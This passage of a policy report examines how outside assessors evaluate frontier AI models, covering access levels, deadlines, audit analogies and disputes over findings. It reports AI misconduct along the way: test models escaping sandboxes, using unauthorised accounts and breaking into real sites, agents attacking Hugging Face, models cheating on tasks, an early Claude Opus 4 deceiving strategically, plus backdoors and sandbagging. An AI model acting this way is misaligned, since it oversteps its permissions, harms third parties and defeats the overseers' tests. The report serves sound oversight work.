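The 2023 cases were also unusually easy to spot, because the companies announced the corrections within weeks. An AI company that blamed "technical problems" for a late assessment would not be exposed in this way unless the assessor could publish its own account. A notice for a late AI assessment should therefore include the assessor's signed answer to whether it has found anything that may change its conclusion. That would work only if the assessment contract did not let the company block the statement.

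### Loss of status: climate targets

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a charity that checks companies' targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A company that publicly commits to setting a target has 24 months to submit one. SBTi used to delete companies from its public list if they missed the deadline. S&P Global reported that in November 2022 SBTi announced it would instead keep them on the list with the label "commitment removed" once a grace period ended in July 2023.

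SBTi applied the label to some very large companies in March 2024. Its *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024) covers a campaign that 1,045 companies joined between 2019 and 2021. Of the 971 companies it analysed, 284 (29%) had commitments removed. Most had missed the deadline for a net-zero target, which covers emissions from their suppliers and customers as well as their own. Bloomberg reported that 239 of 590 companies with net-zero pledges had failed to submit plans in time. The 239 included Microsoft, Walmart and Unilever. About 60% of the companies that lost a net-zero commitment had set a nearer-term target, so the label did not mean a company had done nothing.

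Few of these companies returned. By 2025, 17 of the 239 had obtained approval for a net-zero target and 14 for a near-term one, according to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi*. Others may have had targets under review. When SBTi asked companies that had missed the deadline about their plans, 92% of the 62 respondents said they still intended to submit targets.

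Some companies used other standards. The French retailer Carrefour had its interim targets checked under a scheme the French government originally developed. Unilever kept its 2039 net-zero target but defined net zero differently from SBTi. Seven of the ten companies Trellis contacted did not reply.

The label was more useful for telling companies apart than for making the late ones finish. One participant had complained to SBTi that too many of its peers talked about targets that had not been validated. The label did not obviously deter newcomers. SBTi told Trellis that net-zero submissions more than doubled in 2024, and the number of companies with validated targets of any kind passed 10,000 in January 2026 (SBTi, 2026). Bloomberg noted that investors increasingly wanted SBTi's approval, so the growth may have happened despite the label.

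A company could avoid the label by leaving early, and SBTi excluded some companies that had withdrawn silently during the grace period from its analysis. Other companies were merely disorganised, and had lost track of their commitments when staff left or learned of them only from SBTi's final reminders.

SBTi was also slow to validate targets, and 31% of participants in its survey were disappointed or very disappointed with how long it took. The rule reduced the effect of these delays on companies. The deadline applied to submitting a target, so time spent in SBTi's queue did not count against the company. For net-zero targets, the 24 months began only when SBTi started validating against its new net-zero standard.

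Companies that needed rules from another organization had less protection. An executive at the packaging company DS Smith told edie that he could not set a credible target without final guidance on land emissions, which another body had delayed until 2024. SBTi said it would accept targets based on the draft guidance.

An AI version would need someone to keep a public list of assessments and change a company's entry without its consent. It would also need a much shorter deadline, because a developer may release several models in 24 months.

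### Giving each side its own deadline

Much of the trouble comes from setting a single deadline for both the company and the assessor. A commitment could instead require the company to deliver a working model and the agreed documents by one date, and the assessor to report a fixed number of days after receiving them. If the company delivers a week late, the report and the release both move back a week, so it gains nothing by stalling. If the assessor is late, it gets one short extension and must publish a signed explanation for the delay. If it misses the extended deadline too, the company can release the model with the assessment marked incomplete.

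Suppose the company must deliver the model to the assessor by 1 March, the report is due on 29 March and the launch is planned for 1 April. If the company delivers on 8 March, the report moves to 5 April and the launch to 8 April. If it replaces the model with a substantially different version on 20 March, that counts as a new delivery and the assessor gets another four weeks. This gives a company that wants to launch in April a good reason to stop making substantial changes to the model in March.

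Loss of status better suits the audits of safety controls promised in the White House accord, because they are not tied to a launch that could be delayed. A signatory whose auditor had not reported by the agreed date could be listed publicly as overdue. If the auditor was at fault, it could add a signed explanation.

A dated log of deliveries, failed logins and completed test runs would settle many arguments about who was late, but not all of them. A company may deliver on time and complain that the assessor keeps asking for more, while the assessor replies that its latest findings made the extra tests necessary. The parties would need to agree in advance on how many extra days such a finding can justify.

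## When the company narrows access

A company can deliver its model on the agreed date and then take away something the assessor needs to finish the work. To show that the company has narrowed access, the assessor needs a record of what it first agreed to provide. None of the joint commitments contains one, so the assessment contract has to describe the agreed access precisely enough for a cut to be obvious.

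### A scale for describing access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of assessor access, AL1 to AL3. Each level covers what the assessor can do with the model, what the company tells the assessor about it, and how long the assessor has. Each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | What the assessor can do with the model | What the company discloses | Time |
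|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning, test a version that does not refuse requests, switch safety filters on and off | System prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), training topics in outline, how the safeguards perform, assertions about its own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it (train it further on the assessor's own data) and see how probable it considered each word | Also its test methods in detail and the settings of the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
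| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1, with its 20 days, is more than most assessors get. Charnock and colleagues think the EU's code of practice requires at least AL1, though the code asks only for "appropriate" access and they accept that others may read it differently. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. When they wrote, no outside assessor had tried AL3's deep inspection on a model whose developer keeps it private.

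A company can mix levels, for example by granting AL2 access to the model but only AL1 information, so the contract should list each item of access and information as well as the level. If the company later switches off the assessor's control over the safety filters, both sides can see which promise it has broken.

### What each cut rules out

If the company withdraws access to the version without safeguards, the assessor can no longer estimate the worst case. A released model may decline to help with a cyberattack because it can't or because its developer trained it to refuse, and a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell which. The assessor can still report how the product behaves with its safeguards working, but not how dangerous the model would be if somebody got around them, which is often the question that prompted the assessment.

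A model may score badly because it can't do the task, because it refused halfway through, or because it was holding back. Charnock and colleagues note that its reasoning traces can help separate a refusal or an apparent underperformance from a real limit. If evaluators can't see the traces, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

When a company withholds internal documents, what the assessor loses depends on which ones. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses a four-part classification of information. It is about a company's own auditors, but the same losses apply to outsiders. Without structural information, about how the company is organised, an auditor can't plan properly and understands governance only superficially. Without procedural information, it can judge only what a policy intends. Without operational records, it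 can't test whether controls work in practice. Without technical information, it can say nothing reliable about the model itself. Technical information carries the highest security risk and structural information the lowest, so a company that withholds its organisation chart on security grounds has a weak case.

A company can also give evaluators an assurance instead of documents. For one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. That is better than no information, but METR could not use it to check how OpenAI had run its tests or how close the results were to a danger threshold.

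Staff interviews matter most where nobody wrote anything down. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff to check the accuracy of documents and to look into poorly documented subjects. Suppose a policy requires a safety lead to approve each release. The files may contain every signature, while the safety lead would tell an interviewer that the approvals arrived an hour before launch. Without interviews, an assessor can confirm that the procedure exists and the paperwork is complete, but not that anybody exercised judgement.

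Cutting an assessor's queries makes rare failures harder to detect. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an assessor who makes 300 attempts has about a 26% chance of seeing one, and an assessor who makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Seeing no dangerous answers in 300 attempts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 1%, which would mean many dangerous answers in a product that millions of people use. These calculations also assume that the assessor is asking the right questions, and Charnock and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling covers everything a user might type.

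### When one kind of access can replace another

A company that withdraws one item may offer another in exchange. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when such an exchange is fair. They simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor, and varied the networks' access to a model's internals, number of queries and computing capacity.

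Which resources helped auditors most depended on the question. Extra queries and computing capacity helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In detecting lies told by four large language models, access to a single inner layer helped most, while extra queries and computing capacity helped modestly. When the auditor faced types of lie it had not trained on, more computing capacity helped, but more access did not always help.

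Charnock and colleagues write that the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes, but they also accept that more of one can partly make up for less of another. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which is very hard to find by querying alone even if the assessor has all the training data. On the other hand, an assessor who can see word probabilities needs fewer samples for the same precision, which makes up for some lost days.

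Together, the two papers suggest that extra queries make up for narrower access reasonably well when the assessor is measuring an average, but poorly when it suspects concealment. This is only a rough guide, because Goyal and colleagues ran two of their three tasks on small classifiers they had built themselves, and none of the tasks measured dangerous abilities such as hacking.

### Security reasons and excuses

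Two incidents in July 2026, which OpenAI (2026) described in August, gave companies a strong reason to be careful about access. In each, an outside body was testing OpenAI models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and the models acted on the real internet.

Britain's AI Security Institute had enabled internet access so that the models could download tools as a real attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not how they could use the open internet. The institute later identified 19 events outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol caused two, which involved outside accounts and services it had no permission to use. Another developer's models caused the rest. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

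The test environment at Irregular, the testing firm whose misconfiguration also affected a Meta model, should have had no internet connection, but a mistake left one open. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards, and affected third parties were notified.

OpenAI then promised to review its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how it identifies risky evaluations, how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects for isolation, passwords, monitoring and when to stop a test. It also planned clearer procedures for reporting incidents.

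After incidents like these, a company could reasonably suspend internet access until it had checked the assessor's isolation. It would have less reason to withdraw the version without filters, because the models got out through the network connection. Suspending internet access would still make the tests less realistic, since a model in a sealed environment can't behave quite as a real attacker would. Bringing all the testing in-house doesn't remove the danger, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own test environment.

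Companies have other legitimate worries about outside access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, lists seven security risks from it, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the job ends. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor could use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design. Privacy law and export controls can also stop a company from showing some material to some people.

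Most of these risks can be handled without refusing access. An assessor can work on the company's premises, use a monitored laptop, or query the model through an interface that keeps it on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues match six types of access with their risks and propose safeguards, assigning responsibility to the developer, the assessor or both. A contract could use their scheme to require a company that narrows access to name the risk, explain how the restriction reduces it and offer the closest safe substitute. A company with a real concern should be able to do this in a day, but one avoiding a finding will struggle, particularly if it restricted access just after the assessor shared a bad preliminary result.

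Trade secrets are harder to handle because the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an assessor needs to judge the risk, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Companies were discussing having employees watch assessors who work in their offices, and barring those assessors from working at a rival at the same time. The first measure conflicts with the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who want testing environments where the company can't observe the tests and so can't prepare for them next time. The second would tie up scarce specialists. Either measure could weaken the assessment even if the company proposes it in good faith.

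The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to classify a restriction. OpenAI let the three researchers, from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, read the agents' logs only in its offices. Their detailed work covered one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

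These were mostly opening terms, so they don't count as narrowed access, and OpenAI's return invitations widened them. The extra days mattered because the researchers didn't understand how the agents had organised themselves until their last day. Keeping the logs on site is easy to justify as protection against leaks, but the one-week limit is harder to justify, since researchers who can safely read one week's logs could read another's under the same rules. However, the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company may have considered those records more sensitive. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought that break-in was probably the more important part for judging the incident's severity. OpenAI covered the whole two months in less depth in its own report, and said the collaboration set an important precedent.

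### How financial auditors respond

Financial auditors have a set procedure for a client that withholds evidence. Most of it is in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, which auditors use in many countries. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, has a similar standard, *AS 3105*.

Suppose a retailer's managers won't let the auditor watch the annual stock count. Under ISA 705, the auditor first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee management, usually the board, and looks for the evidence elsewhere, perhaps in delivery and sales records. If that works, the auditor has no scope limitation to report, despite the refusal.

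If it doesn't work, the auditor has to judge how much damage an undetected error could do. If the possible errors could be "material", meaning large enough to matter to readers, but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. If they could be both material and spread throughout the accounts, the auditor must resign where that is practical and legal, and otherwise issue a disclaimer. An auditor who has almost finished may complete the work as far as possible, disclaim, explain why and then resign. Before resigning, the auditor must tell the board about any errors found that would have affected the opinion.

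Under PCAOB standards, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

Both standards also control the wording so that reports don't understate serious gaps. Auditors can't approve accounts "subject to" a problem, because the phrase isn't forceful enough. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor must describe the restriction in the report rather than rely on a client's note to explain it. Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims must write that it "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that it audited them. It can't soften the disclaimer by approving selected items in the same report, and it must still disclose any other serious problems it found.

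An AI assessor could follow nearly the same steps. Suppose a company agrees to tests of hacking and biological risk on a model without safeguards, then withdraws that version for the biology tests. The assessor asks for it back, writes to the board's safety committee and proposes running the tests on the company's premises. If the company refuses, the assessor reports its hacking results as usual and writes that it reached no conclusion on biological risk because the company withdrew that version. If the company withdraws the version from all the tests, the assessor states that it "was engaged to assess" the model and has no conclusion on its worst-case abilities. It can make these statements only if its contract lets it publish the limits on its access.

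The procedure borrowed from auditing works less well for resignation. Under ISA 705, an auditor who resigns may have a legal or professional duty to explain why to regulators or the company's owners. An AI assessor usually has nobody to notify, and its departure may suit the company. A disclaimer that names the missing evidence will often be more useful to the public than a quiet resignation.

### Counting a refusal against the company

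Under these rules, a company that expects its model to fail can refuse access and get a disclaimer, which reaches no conclusion, instead of a bad result. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, treating the refusal itself as evidence against the company. An independent process would settle any disagreement.

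They describe this as consistent with ISA 705 and AS 3105, but neither standard goes that far. Under ISA 705, missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. An adverse opinion, which declares the accounts wrong, requires enough evidence that they are. The closest ISA 705 comes to an adverse inference is a note that restrictions imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. A suspicious auditor would look harder, but couldn't report fraud just because management had restricted access. Courts offer a better precedent, since a judge may let a jury infer that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt its case. But that inference usually depends on intent, which an AI assessor would find difficult to prove.

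The objection to the proposal is that it penalises companies with real security concerns. How strongly a refusal suggests that a company is hiding something depends on how often innocent companies refuse. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have something to hide and 16 of those refuse access. If only eight of the other 80 refuse, for security reasons, then two-thirds of the refusals come from companies with something to hide. If 32 of the 80 refuse, the share falls to one-third, and an assessor that assumed the worst would usually be wrong. The July 2026 incidents probably raised the number of innocent refusals. A strict rule might also push a careful company into giving access to an assessor with poor security.

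The rule is fairer if the inference depends on whether the company refused every safe alternative. A developer that won't send a model to an assessor's servers but offers a supervised room has answered the request. One that also rejects the room, a monitored laptop and a remote interface has few innocent explanations left. Access levels could help too. Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 unlikely to create significant security risks that existing safeguards can't handle, so refusing an AL1 or AL2 item should require a stronger reason than refusing an AL3 one. However, they made that judgement before the July incidents, and AL1 includes the ability to switch off safety filters, as the British institute had done.

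The assessor can also call a company's claim unsupported without calling the model dangerous, for example if the company says its model can't help a novice build a biological weapon and then blocks the tests. The company then gets no credit for the claim, and the assessor doesn't have to guess what the tests would have found.

### When the law keeps the assessor out

Sometimes the law forbids a company from sharing information it would be willing to share. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) ran into this problem in 2013. Technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics had founded it in 2008 to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand users' data or the removal of content. Member companies, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, agreed to let independent assessors check how they handled those demands.

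In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about surveillance by America's National Security Agency. American secrecy law barred companies from discussing many of the orders they had received, even with the assessors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and founding member of GNI, resigned that October. It acknowledged that many in the industry disliked the government's interference and that the companies had asked for permission to disclose more. But it no longer believed that even independent audits would uncover what governments did in secret, and it did not want to lend its name to a process that might miss so much.

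An adverse inference against the companies would have been unfair, since they were obeying the law and had asked for it to be changed. But the assessors were missing as much evidence as if the companies had been hiding it. GNI went ahead with its assessments and in January 2014 announced that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo complied with its principles, while acknowledging that the assessors could not examine secret national security requests.

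The assessors could have handled that gap well with a disclaimer, reporting on ordinary police requests and stating that they had no conclusion on the secret ones. EFF was a member of GNI, not an assessor, so it had no report in which to record such limits. If it thought the scheme appeared to guarantee too much, it could argue from inside or leave.

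## When company and assessor disagree about the findings

An assessor with enough time and all the agreed access may still reach a conclusion that the company rejects. How they can settle the dispute depends on what it is about. They can check the survey if they disagree about how many employees answered it, but they can't look up whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Five kinds of disagreement

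| What they disagree about | Example | Who is best placed to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many staff answered a question | Whoever holds the record, if the other side can see it |
| Method | Whether a model that cheats on a test has passed it | The assessor, under a rule both sides accepted before testing |
| Interpretation | Whether a survey shows that a risk is very low | The assessor in its own report; the company in a published reply |
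| Confidentiality | Whether a passage exposes a trade secret | The company on what is secret; the assessor on whether the gap misleads readers |
| What to do about the result | Whether to release the model | The company, with written reasons |

The company usually holds the records, so an assessor can check a fact only if it knows what to ask for and sees the original record. An assessor that can't check a fact should attribute it to the company. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed OpenAI's assurances, including that no training had directly pushed the model to disguise its reasoning, and stated that it had not verified them and was assuming they were true.

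A disputes procedure does not help when neither the company nor the assessor notices an important fact. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the platforms on which people give feedback on its models, and METR had reviewed a different section. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk that its models posed that month from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

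### One model, three results

People can disagree in good faith about method and reach very different results. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded the runs with cheating and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Its standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which may understate the model's ability because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate it because the model might have failed some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs avoids both assumptions but left too little evidence on long tasks.

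OpenAI and METR did not publicly disagree over these figures, but a company and an assessor could. A developer would prefer the highest figure if it were advertising a capable agent, or the lowest if it had promised extra safeguards above a certain level.

How cheating is scored used to matter much less. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, and METR said the difference would not change its conclusions. For GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI, removing the cheating cut the estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure was more than 20 times the lowest.

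An assessor can avoid choosing between disputed rules by publishing the result under each reasonable one, as METR did. OpenAI recommended something close to this a month earlier, when it asked evaluators to show which successes they had disqualified, why, and how much the result depended on that judgement. But a range doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold that falls within it. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, the 71-hour estimate would require them and the 11-hour estimate would not.

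In that case the two sides need to choose a rule before testing, when neither knows which result it will favour, and the purpose of the test should guide their choice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators state why they developed an evaluation and where its results apply, so that readers can judge the choices behind it. Extracting the answer from hidden files should count as failure if the test is meant to show whether a model can do a week's honest engineering, but as evidence of ability if it is meant to show whether the model can break into things.

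The company and the assessor can have a similar argument about the software around the model. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, because a stripped-down set-up can hide what a model can do. When METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, the estimated time horizon was under an hour, much shorter than with METR's own software, although METR could not make a perfect comparison. If they have time, the two sides could settle the argument by testing the model with both sets of software and reporting the better score.

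### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

The best-documented disagreement over interpretation is in METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the results were no longer very informative, so Anthropic based its "very low" risk rating mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR objected that the form's lowest answer, "Unlikely", was defined as any chance below 50%. All 16 respondents could have put the chance at 40%, and Anthropic would still have recorded that none of them thought the model had reached the threshold.

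Five of them at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that following up only on the worrying answers could push the results downwards, though it had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It also criticised the form for referring to abilities "we don't expect to see".

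METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that partial automation might be enough, since progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own measurements and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

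METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, so Anthropic could fairly call this a vindication. But some of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model on 5 February. A company that promises to show a model is safe before release has not kept that promise if the convincing evidence comes three months later.

METR's method of recording objections would suit other assessors. It labelled each objection by topic (the quality of the reasoning or the clarity of the evidence) and by severity. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to affect the report's main conclusion, a "significant" one added real uncertainty without overturning it, and a "critical" one would probably have changed it. METR found no critical issues. Readers could see that the disagreement was serious but unlikely to change the main conclusion, which a single grade would have hidden.

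### Two versions of one review

During the review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five staff it had contacted never directly answered the crucial question, so Anthropic's claim about "none of the participants" was wrong. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR also noticed that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improved tools, which slightly overstated the result.

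METR expected Anthropic to correct both points. It published two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one of the report as it would read after the corrections, with an appendix listing the differences. It advised readers to use the original. METR (2026) had done much the same in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work.

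The appendix also records that Anthropic answered questions and shared an unpublished supplement. Judging by the edits METR expected, Anthropic accepted the factual correction. It removed nothing from the review and did not use its right to veto publication. The expected edits would correct two phrases, but they would not address the larger criticism, that Anthropic's survey could not support its conclusion. METR's documents do not show whether Anthropic accepted that criticism.

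By publishing both versions of its review, METR kept a record of Anthropic's original mistake and gave the company credit for fixing it. METR listed a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence in the first version, and had no issues with the presentation in the second. However, Anthropic could have quoted the more favorable review before publishing the corrected report. METR promised a further update if the published changes differed in ways that affected its opinion, but it would have been safer to wait for the corrected report before releasing the second review.

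### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that the model deceived people strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Apollo did not believe this version could cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it publicly or internally. The advice is public because Anthropic included it, with a reply, in the *System Card* (2025) for the finished model.

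Anthropic and Apollo largely agreed on the facts. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". But it questioned Apollo's method because most of the tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", none used the kind of instructions an ordinary assistant receives, and some details looked artificial. Anthropic also blamed much of the behaviour on a fault in the early version, which obeyed harmful instructions too readily.

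Anthropic then tried over several rounds to correct the fault, partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally omitted. It released the finished model in May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on that version. It relied on its own similar tests to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

Anthropic released a later version of the model than the one Apollo had warned about, so it did not overrule its assessor. But it judged for itself that the problem was gone, using its own tests even though Apollo's already existed. Rerunning Apollo's tests on the final version would have shown whether the fix had worked, at least under Apollo's artificial conditions. Anthropic's reply also did not address the advice against using the early version internally.

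A company can decide what to do about a finding better than its assessor can, because it knows what safeguards it can add and is responsible for the product, but it also has the most to gain from releasing. An assessor that advises against release should therefore state which version it means and what result would change its mind. If Apollo and Anthropic had agreed in advance that a particular score on the same tests would settle the matter, Anthropic would have had to include that score in its reply or explain why it was missing.

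### Comment rights and approval rights

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 give the company the right to approve what an assessor publishes, not just comment on it. An assessor may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, it discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission, and it gets OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

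The contract's definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's unreleased models and whatever the assessor creates or discovers by using them, so an assessor's own findings about an unreleased model are confidential too. Releasing the model lifts this restriction only in part, because the definition also covers unreleased versions. Companies rarely release a version without safeguards, so findings about the worst a model could do are likely to stay confidential the longest.

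Because the contract's terms are secret, an assessor needs OpenAI's consent to disclose them. In another excerpt, which seems to come from a different agreement, secrecy ends after two years except for trade secrets. At the pace of METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about seven more models would appear before an assessor could publish a finding.

The published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval or set a deadline for its answer. OpenAI says in the accompanying post that it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. The difference matters because a company that rejects a finding can easily call it inaccurate. But the understanding did not limit OpenAI's legal power to block conclusions based on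 non-public information. METR was somewhat reassured, for example, by how OpenAI had caught its model misbehaving, and it knew about some of those incidents only because OpenAI had told it.

OpenAI seems to have used this power sparingly. Its review left METR's conclusions on GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what an earlier review had removed, apparently from the report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of the assurances OpenAI had given. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Both accounts come from the assessor and concern published reports, so they can't rule out that a company has blocked a report entirely.

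There is a good case for letting the company review the text before publication. METR considers such reviews very reasonable because they prevent accidental leaks and let developers share technical details they would otherwise withhold. Without those details, an assessor might have only public information to work with. But a company needs only the right to remove particular secrets to protect them, and METR's recent agreements differ in how much more they allowed.

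| Arrangement | What the company could block | What limited that power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published excerpts, 2025 | Any publication of the assessor's work | No grounds or deadline in the clause |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Conclusions that depended on non-public information | An informal understanding |
| METR's review of Anthropic's report, May 2026 | The whole review | METR could tell the public that a review was under way |
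| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | Non-public information about itself | METR wrote the conclusions and could note important redactions |

Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but METR could speak publicly about it throughout, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact a review but not veto it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. Each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments.

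Even so, METR admitted that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. Assessors are therefore still under pressure even when companies have no approval right.

Redactions need a separate rule because a company knows best what a competitor or attacker could exploit, but also has an interest in treating embarrassing facts as secret. The assessor should decide whether a missing passage would change a reader's view. In its March review, METR (2026) saw Anthropic's unredacted report and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Webull reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's policy now requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public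 risk reports.

A rule could let a company remove evidence but not the conclusion drawn from it. If a company's private figures on computing power convinced an assessor that the company's models were improving unusually fast, the company could strike out the figures. The assessor would still publish its view and say that the supporting evidence is confidential. Readers would have to take more on trust, but they would know what the assessor thought.

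### A sound review sequence

The exchange between METR and Anthropic included most of the steps of a good procedure. METR received the supplementary material on 6 March, sent a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April, delivered both final versions on 27 April, and published on 8 May. Sending the list first gave Anthropic nearly three weeks to correct misunderstandings before the full draft. But nine weeks is too long for an assessment that has to finish before a launch, so such assessments need a shorter sequence with fixed dates.

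1. Before testing, the two sides agree how to score doubtful results and which kinds of information the company may redact.
2. The assessor sends its factual findings as it goes, so that the company can correct errors early.
3. The assessor sends a complete draft, including its conclusions.
4. The company has a week to comment. It ties each comment to a passage and labels it as a matter of fact, method, interpretation, confidentiality or response. If it misses the deadline, the assessor can publish.
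5. The assessor answers each comment in a log, accepting it or giving a reason for rejecting it.
6. The assessor decides the final text, apart from the agreed redactions, and publishes it with the log and any reply from the company.

In the earlier example, a company delivers a model on 1 March and the report is due on 29 March. The assessor could send its draft on 18 March, receive comments by 25 March and spend the last four days answering them. That leaves 17 days for testing and writing, which is a drawback when time is already short. The assessor can recover some of the lost time by testing while it waits for comments, provided it tells the company about any new result that changes the draft.

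OpenAI has already kept a similar log, though with the roles reversed. While preparing to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published its own summary of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025, so readers can compare the two accounts.

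A log of the company's comments also discourages assessors from quietly softening their findings. Without one, an assessor could change "the evidence is inadequate" to "the evidence could be stronger" after a phone call from the company, and nobody outside would know. An assessor that has to record the comment and its reason for accepting it will think harder about the change. The log may contain secrets, so the company needs the same right to redact it as it has for the report.

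An assessor that has the last word will sometimes publish a mistake, so the company's reply should appear in the same document, where readers of the finding will see it. If the company later proves a factual error, the assessor should add a dated correction and leave the original text visible.

A company and its assessor don't have to agree before publishing. Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of its models, together with one internal review and one by METR. It did not endorse every concern in the reviews and thought more discussion might have resolved some of the disagreements, but it chose not to wait for a consensus. That works when readers only have to weigh two opinions. But when the disputed finding determines whether a company has broken its commitment, giving the assessor the last word lets it rule on a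 dispute over its own finding, and the company can reasonably ask for an arbitrator.

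## Sending a dispute to an independent decision-maker

An arbitrator is a private judge. Two sides agree, usually in a contract signed before any dispute arises, that a neutral person will decide their disputes and that they will obey the decision, called an award. If the loser doesn't obey, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty that requires their courts to enforce awards made abroad. Courts can refuse only on a few grounds, such as an unfair procedure, and they don't normally review whether the arbitrator's decision was correct.

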